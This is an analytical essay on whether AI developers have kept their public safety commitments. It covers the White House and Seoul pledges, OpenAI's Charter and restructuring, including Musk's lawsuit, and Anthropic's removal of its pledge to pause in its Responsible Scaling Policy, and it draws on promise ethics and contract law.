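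The audit can't show whether the commitments changed what companies did, because Wang and colleagues did not score the companies as they were before July 2023 or compare them with similar companies that never signed. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, but they would have done that anyway to sell the models. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the eight that joined in September averaged 45%. The researchers suspect the first group's practices already fitted the commitments better.

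A government deciding whether to ask for more pledges needs to know whether the old ones had any effect, but this matters less in judging whether the companies kept their word. A guest who promises to come to dinner and does so has kept her promise, even if she would have come anyway. The audit's evidence ends three weeks before Biden left office, so it doesn't show how the companies behaved after the people they had made the promises to were gone.

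### The Seoul commitments and the Munich accord

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Nine of them had already signed the White House commitments. The other seven included xAI, the French developer Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu, now called Z.ai. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below the limits in its framework.

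The promise to publish a framework is easier to check than anything on the White House list, because it has a deadline and anyone can look for the result. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), neither Mistral nor Z.ai had a published framework 16 months after the deadline, so both seem to have broken their promise. A framework shown only to staff or a regulator would not fulfil a promise to publish.

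Publishing a framework is easier than following it, however. xAI has one, but the index's reviewers found no procedure linking its danger limits to its release decisions. Outsiders can find out whether a company will hold back a model only when one of its models crosses a limit, and only if the company admits that it did.

The Munich accord of February 2024 was narrower. The 27 AI and social media companies that eventually signed it promised to combat deceptive AI content in that year's elections. The Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) assessed them on eight commitments, using their answers to a senator's letter, their updates on the accord's website and their replies to the center's own questions. About 85% gave the senator some answer, but only 12 of the 27 replied to the center. Across all three sources, companies addressed an average of about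 two-thirds of the commitments.

Some answers were specific. Google described a €25 million contribution to a fact-checking fund. X wrote that its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation but did not explain what those teams did.

The Brennan Center accepted the companies' own accounts of their work, so a company that did little could have got a good rating by describing it well, and a company that told nobody about its work would have got a bad rating however much it had done. But the signatories had also promised to be open with the public about their efforts, so a company that ignored all three requests had probably broken at least that commitment.

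### What the AI Safety Index measures

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, published the fourth edition of its index in July 2026. Its staff gathered evidence on nine companies under 37 headings until 3 June, mostly from public sources, and five of the companies also answered a survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each heading, and the institute averaged their grades. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

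The index also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to certain danger limits. Some now make a pause depend on what their competitors do. Anyone can check this finding without relying on the index's grades by comparing the old and new versions of the published policies. A company that rewrites a pledge has not always broken it, though, because it may have reserved the right to revise it.

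The grades are a poor guide to which companies have kept their promises. A company would fail without breaking its word if it promised nothing and did nothing, and one that kept only half of its many promises might do quite well. One of the 37 headings is whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until scientists agree that it is safe. An honest and careful company could reasonably reject that call.

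Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several of the experts have prominently warned about advanced AI. Mistral objected that the method penalises developers that publish their models' weights and leave safety controls to the businesses that use them. That may be a fair complaint about Mistral's grade, but publishing weights did not stop the company from publishing the framework it had promised in Seoul.

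### Whether a new government can release the companies

The recipient of a promise can release whoever made it, so it matters who received the White House commitments. The companies never specified the recipient, which might have been Biden's administration, the United States government as a lasting institution, or the public.

Even if the companies made their commitments only to Biden's administration, the end of that administration does not by itself release them. A promise to drive a friend to her wedding lapses if she calls the wedding off, because there is nothing left for it to achieve. The point of these commitments was to protect people from dangerous AI, which is still possible, so they are more like a promise to a dying man to look after his children.

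It is more natural to think that the companies promised the government as an institution. If a builder promises a mayor that he will repair the town's bridge, he still owes the town the repair after she loses an election. On this view, Donald Trump's administration inherited the right to hold the companies to their promises in January 2025. It could give up that right, but someone with the authority to speak for the government would have to tell the companies that they were free. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, but Wang and colleagues point out that the commitments were not undone. A government can cancel its own order without releasing companies from the promises they made to it.

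Years of official indifference usually don't release a company from its commitments, just as a borrower still owes money to a lender who never mentions the loan. Silence can count as release if it misleads someone. If the borrower tells the lender that he considers the debt forgiven and is about to spend the money, and the lender says nothing, the borrower has some excuse for thinking he is free. A company could use this excuse only if it had openly announced that it was dropping a commitment and given the government a chance to object. If it stopped quietly, officials may have been silent only because they didn't know.

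A company can hardly argue that the government has lost interest in safety testing under the new administration. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the White House has given the leading developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors, and that the government now in effect approves new models before release.

A company could argue instead that the commitments have expired, because the companies intended them to last only until regulation replaced them. But Congress has passed none of the three bills that Hashim and colleagues describe. One of those bills would make the present system of approval formal, which suggests that the system isn't yet regulation in the ordinary sense. Even a strong law on testing would replace only the commitments that cover substantially the same issues. A company that needed a licence for its models would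 still have promised to protect children's safety and people's privacy.

The government's power to release the companies may also have limits. A father can forgive a debt owed to him, but if he manages a debt owed to his daughter, he can forgive it only for her benefit. If the government holds these commitments on the public's behalf, it needs a reason connected with the public's interest to release the companies. Elected officials can fairly judge that a commitment has become useless or harmful. But a company that obtained its release by funding a politician's campaign would still be bound.

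There is some evidence that the companies made their commitments to the public. Biden said the commitments would help the industry fulfil its "fundamental obligation to Americans", according to Transformer, and the companies grouped half of them under the heading of trust. If so, no one person could release the companies. Trump's election in November 2024 isn't good evidence that voters released them collectively, even though he had promised to repeal Biden's order, because people voted for him for many reasons and the companies' commitments weren't on the ballot. Good enough regulation would still end the commitments, even if they were made to the public.

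The companies probably made their promises to the government for the public's sake, and the more precise promises probably still bind them. The change of administration did more damage to the vague ones. Someone who receives a promise can ask for proof, reject a poor excuse and say what she understood the words to mean. If nobody does this, the company decides by itself what it promised. An official who had helped write the seventh commitment, for example, could have called a company and asked what it had done to empower its safety team, and they would have had to agree on what counted.

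## OpenAI's founding mission and changes of leadership and structure

The White House commitments outlasted the administration that received them. In OpenAI's case, the organisation that made the promises has changed. It began in 2015 as a charity with no shareholders, but its models now belong to a for-profit company. The charity, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, held about 26% of the company's shares when the company took its present form in October 2025.

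### What OpenAI undertook

Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, two of the founders, introduced OpenAI to the public in December 2015. OpenAI (2015) described itself as a non-profit that would build value "for everyone rather than shareholders". Most of the announcement described aims. It said OpenAI would strongly encourage its researchers to publish, for example, but not that it would require them to. The founding documents were firmer than the announcement. In her *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounted that the founders set up OpenAI to "seek to open source technology for the public benefit" and not for anyone's private gain.

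OpenAI has since removed the word "safely" from one sentence of its founding announcement. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reprinted the sentence on the day of the announcement, when it expressed the hope that AI would be as evenly distributed "as is possible safely". On OpenAI's website the phrase is now "as possible". The edit is small, but judging whether a company has kept its word requires knowing what it originally wrote.

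In April 2018 OpenAI published a Charter, again addressed to the public. It stated OpenAI's mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits everyone, and defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI feared a race that left no time for safety precautions, so it made the unusual pledge to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the rival would succeed within two years.

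The pledge in OpenAI's 2018 Charter is conditional, but it applies beyond 2018, because OpenAI presented the Charter as a guide for the whole of AGI's development. Its weakness is that OpenAI decides which rivals are value-aligned. In the Charter, OpenAI also qualified its earlier enthusiasm for openness, saying that it expected to publish less of its research for safety reasons.

Brockman and Sutskever spoke for OpenAI again in March 2019, when they told investors, recruits and the public about a new for-profit arm, OpenAI LP, which the charity would control. OpenAI (2019) explained that it needed billions of dollars. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything above the caps would go to the charity. OpenAI warned that it might change this structure, but called itself "committed—legally and personally—to our mission". Every investor and employee had to sign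 an agreement that the duty to the Charter came first, even if they lost their whole stake.

By 2019, then, OpenAI had told people that its mission was permanent but that it might revise the profit caps. Abandoning the mission would therefore break its word, while changing the caps would not necessarily do so. Years later, OpenAI was still using both the caps and the Charter to reassure people. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, it cited the caps and the Charter's clause about assisting a rival as ways it had tried to align its incentives with a good outcome. A company that offers a pledge as a reason to trust it can't easily dismiss that pledge later as an old strategy document.

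In July 2023 Sutskever and his colleague Jan Leike announced a team to work on aligning AI much more capable than humans, meaning getting it to do what people intend. OpenAI said it would give the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. The announcement also advertised jobs, so some researchers may have joined because of it. Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had struggled to get computing power, and Fortune reported, citing unnamed people, that it had never received the 20%.

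OpenAI said that other teams would continue the work, and the four years do not end until July 2027, so it could in theory still keep its pledge. The pledge has also become easier to meet. If OpenAI now has ten times the computing power it had in July 2023, the pledge would take up only 2% of it. But OpenAI has not published figures that would let anyone check, and the team that could have asked for the rest no longer exists.

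### A new board and a new company

On 17 November 2023 the charity's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying publicly that it no longer had confidence in his ability to lead. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. The Charter did not change, but according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure*, the episode started the company's effort to restructure.

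OpenAI proposed ending its charity's control over the business but dropped the plan in May 2025 under pressure from critics and officials. It needed to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based, because they protect charitable assets. OpenAI's lawyers told California Attorney General Rob Bonta in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that critics misunderstood the company's "ongoing commitment to its founding principles".

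In October 2025 the for-profit arm became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. OpenAI signed the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with Attorney General Rob Bonta, who acted on behalf of the people of California. Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings set her own conditions for not objecting to the restructuring. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints and removes the company's directors, and the foundation's safety committee can stop a release. Jennings's terms, listed in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), required at least two of the foundation's directors, including the committee's chair, to be off the company's board within a year.

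The coalition Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the result contrary to the charitable mission but "a substantial improvement" on the original plan, mainly because the company's directors must put the mission before shareholders in decisions about safety and security. Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen was more critical, telling The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the charity's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The charity's board did try to impose its judgement in November 2023 but failed, which is awkward for both Weissman and OpenAI.

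OpenAI removed the caps on profit, and the foundation received ordinary shares in exchange. To compare the two arrangements roughly, suppose the caps had totalled $250 billion, slightly less than the figure OpenAI gave in evidence. The foundation would have received nothing until investors and staff had received that much, and everything after that. It now holds 26% of the shares and receives that proportion of returns from the first dollar, so it does better than under the caps if total returns stay below about $340 billion. If they reach $1 trillion, it gets $260 billion instead of $750 billion.

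The caps had already loosened by then. Microsoft's 2023 investment came with a limit of $60 billion that would rise by 20% a year from 2025, reaching about $370 billion after ten years. Even so, OpenAI had told the public in 2019 that success would bring in vastly more than it owed investors and that this surplus would belong to the charity, but the restructuring gave most of the surplus away.

### Musk's lawsuit

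Elon Musk was OpenAI's co-chair until February 2018 and one of its largest donors. He gave about $38 million, including $5 million a quarter in 2016 and 2017 and $12.7 million for office rent up to September 2020. In August 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in federal court. He mainly claimed that they had breached a charitable trust, a legal duty to use a gift for the charitable purpose the donor specified. He said he had given on the condition that OpenAI remain non-profit and open source. He also accused them of fraud and unjust enrichment, and accused Microsoft of helping them.

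Much of the evidence concerned a few weeks in 2017, when the founders argued about how to raise more money. Musk wrote that he would stop funding OpenAI until the others made "a firm commitment to stay". Altman answered, "i remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" In November Brockman wrote in his private notes that they could not say they were committed to the non-profit, because if they changed its form three months later, "then it was a lie".

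Saying that you are enthusiastic about something is not in itself a promise. But Altman was replying to Musk, a donor who had just asked for a commitment, and he would have known that Musk was likely to take the reply as one. Brockman's notes could show either that Brockman was deceiving Musk or that he was working out what he could honestly tell him. If Brockman and Altman already meant to create a for-profit while letting Musk believe otherwise, they wronged him even if they had promised nothing.

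Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, also seems to have thought the donors had been given the impression that OpenAI would remain open. In March 2018 he doubted that they had funded an open effort so that OpenAI could "build a closed, for profit thing on its back".

OpenAI (2025) asked the judge to reject the claims without a trial. It argued that Musk had given money for its general purposes without conditions, and had suspected as early as 2017 that he was "being swindled". The argument that nobody promised permanence has some merit. In January 2018 Brockman told Musk only that OpenAI would try its best to remain a non-profit, and Musk had proposed attaching it to his car company, Tesla, "as its cash cow". The judge had earlier called the existence of a charitable trust "a toss-up", according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. In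 January 2026 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the facts were disputed enough for a jury.

The trial lasted three weeks, and Musk, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, all testified. According to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), Musk told the jury that "it's not OK to steal a charity". Altman and Brockman testified that Musk had demanded control, stopped paying when they refused, and sued only after founding a competitor, xAI.

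On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it and dismissed the claims. According to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026), the jurors answered only the first question on the verdict form. Neither they nor the judge decided whether OpenAI had made Musk a promise or broken it.

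Both sides have claimed more than that. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, told reporters the jury had found that Musk's stories were "just that: stories". Musk wrote that Altman and Brockman had undoubtedly stolen a charity, and that the only question was when. The Decoder (2026) reported that he announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit the next day. No appeal court appears to have ruled yet. He may struggle, because the timing of his suit is a question of fact, and the judge said that substantial evidence supported the jury, according to Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*.

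Musk's delay in suing does not cancel any moral obligation OpenAI had to him, but his earlier silence may matter as evidence that he consented. Altman sent him the terms of the for-profit arm in August 2018 and a draft announcement the following March. Musk did not reply to either, and after the announcement he asked only that OpenAI make clear he had no financial interest in it. That gave OpenAI some reason to think he did not object. It had less reason to think he accepted what followed, because no evidence suggests Altman told him that the charity had transferred substantially all its assets. In any case, Musk could release OpenAI only from its obligations to him, not from the commitments it made to everyone in its Charter.

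### Whether promises outlast the people who made them

Altman and Brockman, who spoke for OpenAI at the beginning, still run it as chief executive and president, so neither can argue that someone else made its early commitments. It is harder to say whether those commitments bind the directors who joined after November 2023 and the staff. OpenAI employed about 100 people in March 2019 and about 4,500 in 2026, so at least 97% of its 2026 staff joined after it published the Charter.

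Thomas Jefferson thought that the dead had no authority over the living. In a letter to James Madison in 1789, he calculated from mortality tables that half the adults then alive would be dead in about 19 years, and concluded that no constitution, law or public debt should bind people for longer than that. Thomas Paine also rejected the authority of the dead in *Rights of Man* (1791). Parliament had claimed in 1688 to bind the English and their descendants for ever, and Paine called such "governing beyond the grave" a ridiculous tyranny.

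Neither argument helps OpenAI much. Joining a company is a choice, unlike being born into a country, and OpenAI told those joining in its 2019 paperwork that the Charter came first. A director who dislikes that obligation can decline the seat. Even under Jefferson's limit, OpenAI would be bound by its 2015 promises until 2034.

Governments have mostly ignored Jefferson's advice about debt. In 2015 Britain redeemed its remaining First World War bonds, although no minister in office had been alive when it borrowed the money. Treaties also survive elections, because few countries would sign one that lapsed whenever the other side changed its leader. Companies, too, rely on commitments outlasting the leaders who made them. When OpenAI restructured, it agreed to buy another $250 billion of computing services from Microsoft (Fortune, 2025), and Microsoft expects future directors to pay. The philosopher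 Janna Thompson has argued that people who make commitments for their successors to keep must keep those of their predecessors. On that view, OpenAI's present directors can't bind the next board to its agreement with Microsoft while disowning what an earlier board told the public.

OpenAI gained from its promises, though a sceptic can object that the public paid nothing for the Charter, whereas Microsoft will supply something for its money. Donors gave OpenAI money and governments gave it tax exemptions. Brockman told Musk in 2018 that its "biggest tool is the moral high ground". Madison made a similar point when he replied to Jefferson that the living inherit improvements the dead made and owe something in return. A company that still benefits from the reputation and research its early promises helped to build has also inherited those promises.

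Jefferson and Paine are more persuasive about methods. OpenAI's founders could not have known in 2015 how dangerous it might be to publish a powerful model, and it would be foolish to hold their successors to openness if openness endangered the people it was meant to help. This justifies changing how OpenAI pursues its mission, provided it explains why, but it doesn't entitle new directors to decide that the mission was a mistake because they would prefer another.

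### What has to stay the same

If obligations pass to a company's later members, there must be some way to tell when it is still the same company. In *Successor Identity* (2019), which addresses this problem for corporate crime, the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis criticised the rule that a company formed by a merger or reorganisation always answers for its predecessors' crimes. Roughly, he thinks liability should depend on whether the new company has kept the features that led the old one to offend. If reform has removed those features, punishing the new company may achieve nothing and be unfair.

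That test of character is sensible for punishment but a poor one for promises. If a careful company pledged to put safety first and then became reckless, it might count as a different company under the test, and so be free of the pledge, precisely because it had lost the qualities that made it likely to keep its word. But a change of character doesn't cancel an obligation, just as a man who borrows money while sober and hard-working still owes it after he starts drinking heavily.

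A company's legal identity is no better a guide, since the company could then escape any promise by moving its business into a new legal entity. Peter French's account of corporate decisions is more useful because the rules that make a decision the company's own can survive a complete change of staff, which explains how a new board can inherit the old one's commitments. But those rules can change too, as OpenAI's did in 2019 and 2025.

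To decide whether a promise still binds an organisation, it seems better to ask whether the organisation kept the benefits, knew about the promise and can now carry it out than whether it is strictly the same organisation that made it. If it meets all three conditions, it has little ground for complaint when others hold it to the promise.

### The foundation and the company

OpenAI's restructuring makes it difficult to say which body the Charter binds. The foundation is the 2015 charity under a new name, and that charity published the Charter. But in 2019 it moved all its employees and almost all its intellectual property into the for-profit arm. It no longer builds anything, so it cannot itself carry out the Charter's commitment to stop competing with a rival under certain conditions. OpenAI Group could carry it out, but it did not exist until 2025, after the Charter was published.

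If a baker promises a school bread every morning, then moves her ovens and staff into a new company that she controls, the promise binds both her and the company. The company has to bake the bread even though it never promised anything, because it took the ovens knowing about the promise. The baker no longer has ovens, but she has to use her control to make sure that the company bakes.

By the same reasoning, OpenAI Group has to keep the Charter's promises about how it develops AI, and the foundation has to appoint directors who will keep them and remove any who won't. The foundation would break its own promise if it let the company ignore the Charter, even if it had never approved a particular decision. If the foundation gave up control, the company would still owe what it owed before, just as the school could still expect its bread if the baker sold the bakery to someone who knew about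 the arrangement.

This supervision is less convincing because the foundation and the company share directors. Delaware required only two of the foundation's directors to be independent of the company's board, so the others may be checking their own decisions. Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reports that OpenAI did not respond to questions about how it would keep the foundation independent. This is partly why the agreements with the attorneys general matter. Each state now has an official who received OpenAI's assurances and can ask whether it has kept them, which nobody could clearly do for the Charter.

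### New people or a new purpose

Aristotle asked in the *Politics* whether a city that changes its government is still the same city, and whether it must honour the old government's contracts. He thought a city's identity depends more on its constitution than on its inhabitants, just as the same singers can form a comic chorus one day and a tragic one the next. But he treated the question of contracts as separate. He was right to, because otherwise a ruler could cancel the city's debts by rewriting its constitution.

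In November 2023 OpenAI replaced most of the directors who had dismissed Altman but did not change its purpose. Its obligations therefore stayed the same, but it may have become less likely to keep them, because the new directors had seen what happened to a board that acted against the chief executive. Replacing people can weaken a promise in practice even when its wording stays the same, which leaves no revised text for anyone to object to.

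A board that rewrites its organisation's purpose is trying to change what the organisation owes, and it can't do that alone. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reports that "safely" has disappeared from the mission statement in OpenAI's tax filings. The version for 2024, which Willison (2026) reproduces in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, is a single sentence about ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity.

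This is less serious than it looks, because OpenAI could shorten its summary of the promise without withdrawing the promise. The sentence is almost identical to the mission in the 2018 Charter, which also omitted the word "safely", and the 2025 agreements gave safety more legal weight than it had before.

There is a stronger case that OpenAI has abandoned the clause about assisting a rival. In April 2026, Altman listed five principles in *Our principles* (2026), including a willingness to change OpenAI's positions as it learns more. The clause was not among them, though he expected periods when OpenAI would need to work with other AGI projects on safety. Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer competitor. By June, OpenAI (2026) was describing the five principles as guiding its work.

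OpenAI might have good reasons to drop the clause, since people disagree about what counts as AGI and a competitor might not want its help. But Altman promised in the same post to be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change", and he did not mention the clause or the Charter. The clause would seldom have forced OpenAI to stop work, because OpenAI had always kept the right to judge which rivals qualified. But it did give OpenAI a duty to explain itself if it kept competing after a careful rival pulled ahead.

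## Anthropic's pledge to pause and the pressure of competition

In its Charter, OpenAI promised to help a careful rival that pulled ahead. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, committed in September 2023 to stop building more powerful models whenever it could not make them safe enough. This could have forced it to fall behind its competitors. It dropped the commitment in February 2026, mainly because they might carry on regardless.

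People disagree about whether Anthropic had really promised to pause, and whether competition can excuse a company from such a promise. Nobody disputes the wording of the policy, because Anthropic has published every version.

### How the policy changed

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) set out AI Safety Levels, modelled loosely on the rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. More dangerous models required stronger safeguards. Level 2 covered the models of the time. Level 3 would begin when a model substantially raised the risk of deliberate catastrophe, such as an attack that killed thousands, or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to apply the safeguards.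 It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause.

Anthropic had already explained in a footnote that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous, because that reasoning would lead to a "race to the bottom". It also said it might loosen its rules in an "extreme emergency", for example if a rogue state was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent and AI could help to prevent it. Even then, it would loosen them only in consultation with governments and would explain its decision publicly as far as possible. Competition from a commercial rival with a better model would not have come close to being such an emergency.

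Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from October 2024, had a much wider escape clause. It applied if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and this seriously endangered the world. Anthropic "might decide to lower" its own safeguards in that case, because its models would add little to the risk. It would then have to acknowledge the overall danger, including from its own models, and "invest significantly" in persuading the US government to act. The clause no longer required that the other developer be anything like a rogue state or that Anthropic consult a government first.

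Anthropic put this clause in a footnote and left it out of its list of the version's most notable changes. Version 2.2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last before the rewrite, still called the policy a "public commitment not to train or deploy" catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped the pledge to pause. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It promises to keep its existing Level 3 protections, which are meant to stop people with basic scientific training from using its models to make chemical or biological weapons. Stronger measures, such as security that could stop a hostile state from stealing model weights, are now recommendations to the industry, and Anthropic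 does not commit to following them alone.

Anthropic replaced the pledge with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that it calls "not hard commitments", and Risk Reports, which it will publish every three to six months. In these reports it must assess the danger from its models and explain why the benefits justify the danger. If it decides to go ahead largely because competitors' models are dangerous anyway, it must compare itself with those competitors. It must also get approval from its board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that it consults on changes to the policy.

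Anthropic would still delay a model in two situations, both involving AI capable enough to speed up AI research dramatically. If it had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have such a model, it would wait until it could make a strong case that the risk was contained. If it had strong evidence that all the competitors with such models could make that case, it would wait until its own safeguards were as good as theirs. But Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either applies.

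In version 3.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from April, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this was right. By July, in version 3.4 (2026), it also said that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other situations. This is an intention to consider pausing, which Anthropic could fulfil without ever doing so. Anthropic also changed who can check its work. The Trust gained the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. But Anthropic now guarantees the unredacted reports to at least 200 employees, whereas it had previously promised them to all staff with regular clearance.

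### Why Anthropic changed it

Anthropic's main argument is that the danger to the public depends on what every developer does. If one paused while the others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons when it announced the new version. The thresholds had been harder to recognise than it expected. Its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can't argue that the risk is low, but passing these tests doesn't prove that the risk is high. Longer laboratory studies take so long that more powerful models are available before the results are. Politicians had also become more interested in economic growth than in AI safety. And some safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. The research institute RAND had described security against the most capable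 states as "currently not possible".

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argued that the old policy also distorted people's judgement. He said staff were under great pressure to find that a model had not crossed one of the higher thresholds, because Anthropic might have had to stop for years if it had. He did not think they had made any unreasonable decisions. But two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of the lower thresholds, the ability to fully replace a junior researcher, and acknowledged that ruling this out required more subjective assessments than it would like.

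Anthropic made the change during a dispute with the US military over how the military could use its models. The dispute probably did not prompt the change, because Karnofsky had been pressing for it since February 2025.

The ambiguity of the thresholds is a weaker reason for changing the policy than it seems, because the old policy already required Anthropic to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was safely below it. Anthropic did this in May 2025, when it switched on the Level 3 safeguards without proof that they were necessary. The ambiguity mainly weakened the hope that clear evidence of danger would persuade other companies and governments to act.

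The pressure on staff is a more serious problem, but a company can reduce it without removing the consequences of an unwelcome finding. It could let someone with no stake in the result decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Under the old policy, Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy made that decision. Karnofsky replies that few outside reviewers have the necessary expertise and independence, and that an unreasonable reviewer could do a lot of damage because the company could not rebut them without revealing secrets. Those are reasons to start by giving outsiders a limited role, which is roughly what Anthropic has done with its Risk Reports.

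In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund compared three options for Anthropic. It could have kept the pledge and paused when it had to, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the pledge and used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to argue that its own models added little risk. Or it could drop the pledge openly, explain why and introduce other measures. Williams and Freund initially disliked the change but came to prefer the third option, because they think a company should be honest about its constraints rather than keep commitments it won't follow.

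Honesty is a good reason to prefer the third option to the second, but not to the first, unless we already assume that Anthropic would not have paused. Someone who tells a lender that he won't repay a loan is more honest than someone who hides from her, but he still owes the money. The temptation that worries Williams and Freund remains under the new policy, because Anthropic can still justify a release by pointing to its competitors. However, the board and the Trust must now approve that argument when it plays a major role.

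A fourth option for Anthropic was to keep the pledge until it had to choose. It wrote in version 3.0 that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". Karnofsky considered waiting but thought it would leave staff with two incompatible plans, one based on the old requirements and one on achievable goals. He also feared that a last-minute reversal would teach other companies that they could scrap such pledges as soon as they became inconvenient, though an early reversal could teach them much the same lesson.

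### Whether Anthropic had promised to pause

If Anthropic could revise its policy at will, it had made no promise about pausing. Its defenders argue that the policy was always open to revision. In 2023 the company described it as a framework that would "evolve over time" and set out a procedure for changing it that involved consulting the Trust and getting the board's approval.

Oliver Habryka, who heads the non-profit Lightcone Infrastructure, understood it differently. He says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company and that he should hold Anthropic to it. If Anthropic thought it could drop the pledge at any time, he argues, it should have called the policy an internal document published for transparency. Other critics say people made career decisions because of the pledge.

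Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specific accounts of who promised what and who relied on it. But he accepts that many people thought Anthropic had bound itself, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. Williams and Freund agree that the company failed to correct it.

These employees may have had no authority to commit the company, so Habryka's evidence doesn't settle the question. It does show how people inside Anthropic understood the policy, and the company's public statements encouraged the same reading. In 2023, Anthropic wrote that it expected the Level 3 requirements to be "difficult, binding constraints". Economists call a constraint binding when it limits what someone does, so Anthropic may have been predicting that the requirements would be hard on the company, rather than promising never to change them. But a company that commits to rules it expects to be difficult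 gives people reason to think it will keep them when they become difficult.

In 2024, Anthropic also admitted to four small failures to follow the policy, including finishing a set of tests three days late. By reporting such minor lapses, the company treated its policy as a set of rules, and outsiders could reasonably do the same.

The right to revise a commitment usually has limits, even if unstated. A babysitter who says she will adjust the children's bedtime as she gets to know them has not reserved the right to leave before their parents return. In 2023 Anthropic expected most revisions to be "incremental", such as adding a new level or improving a test. Paley's rule requires us to read the policy as Anthropic must have expected others to read it. On that reading, the company had kept the right to change how it decided when to pause, but probably not the right to remove the pause altogether.

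The wider escape clause complicates this, because from October 2024 anyone who read the footnotes could see that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a competitor behaved dangerously. So an engineer who took a job there in early 2024 because of the pledge has a stronger complaint than one who joined in 2025. On a reliance theory of promising, this difference would matter a great deal.

Nothing Anthropic has published suggests that by February 2026 it had reached the point where its pledge required a pause, so it does not seem to have broken the pledge by carrying on. Critics can object only that it withdrew the pledge before reaching that point. That can still be wrong, just as a caterer who cancels a month before a wedding lets the couple down. But cancelling a month early is much better than cancelling on the day, and Anthropic deserves some credit for not waiting until it had a dangerous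 model to sell.

### When competition is an excuse

Competition can release a company from a commitment if the company said in advance that it would. If a rival had met the condition in the 2024 escape clause, and Anthropic had lowered its safeguards and done what the clause required, Anthropic would have kept its word. But it did not use the clause, and by its own account the situation it feared had not arisen. Anthropic can therefore cite the clause as evidence that it had warned people, but not as permission to drop the pledge.

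An unforeseen change can also release someone from a promise. In 1902 a man named Henry agreed to rent rooms in London for two days to watch Edward VII's coronation procession. The King fell ill and officials postponed the procession. An English court ruled that Henry did not have to pay the rest of the rent, because both sides had assumed the procession would take place.

A promise can also simply become more expensive to keep. When the Suez Canal closed in 1956, a firm that had agreed to ship Sudanese groundnuts to Hamburg argued that it was no longer bound, because the ships would have to go round Africa. The House of Lords ruled that it was still bound. These rulings concern legal contracts, but most people would draw a similar moral distinction between a promise that has lost its purpose and one that has become inconvenient to keep.

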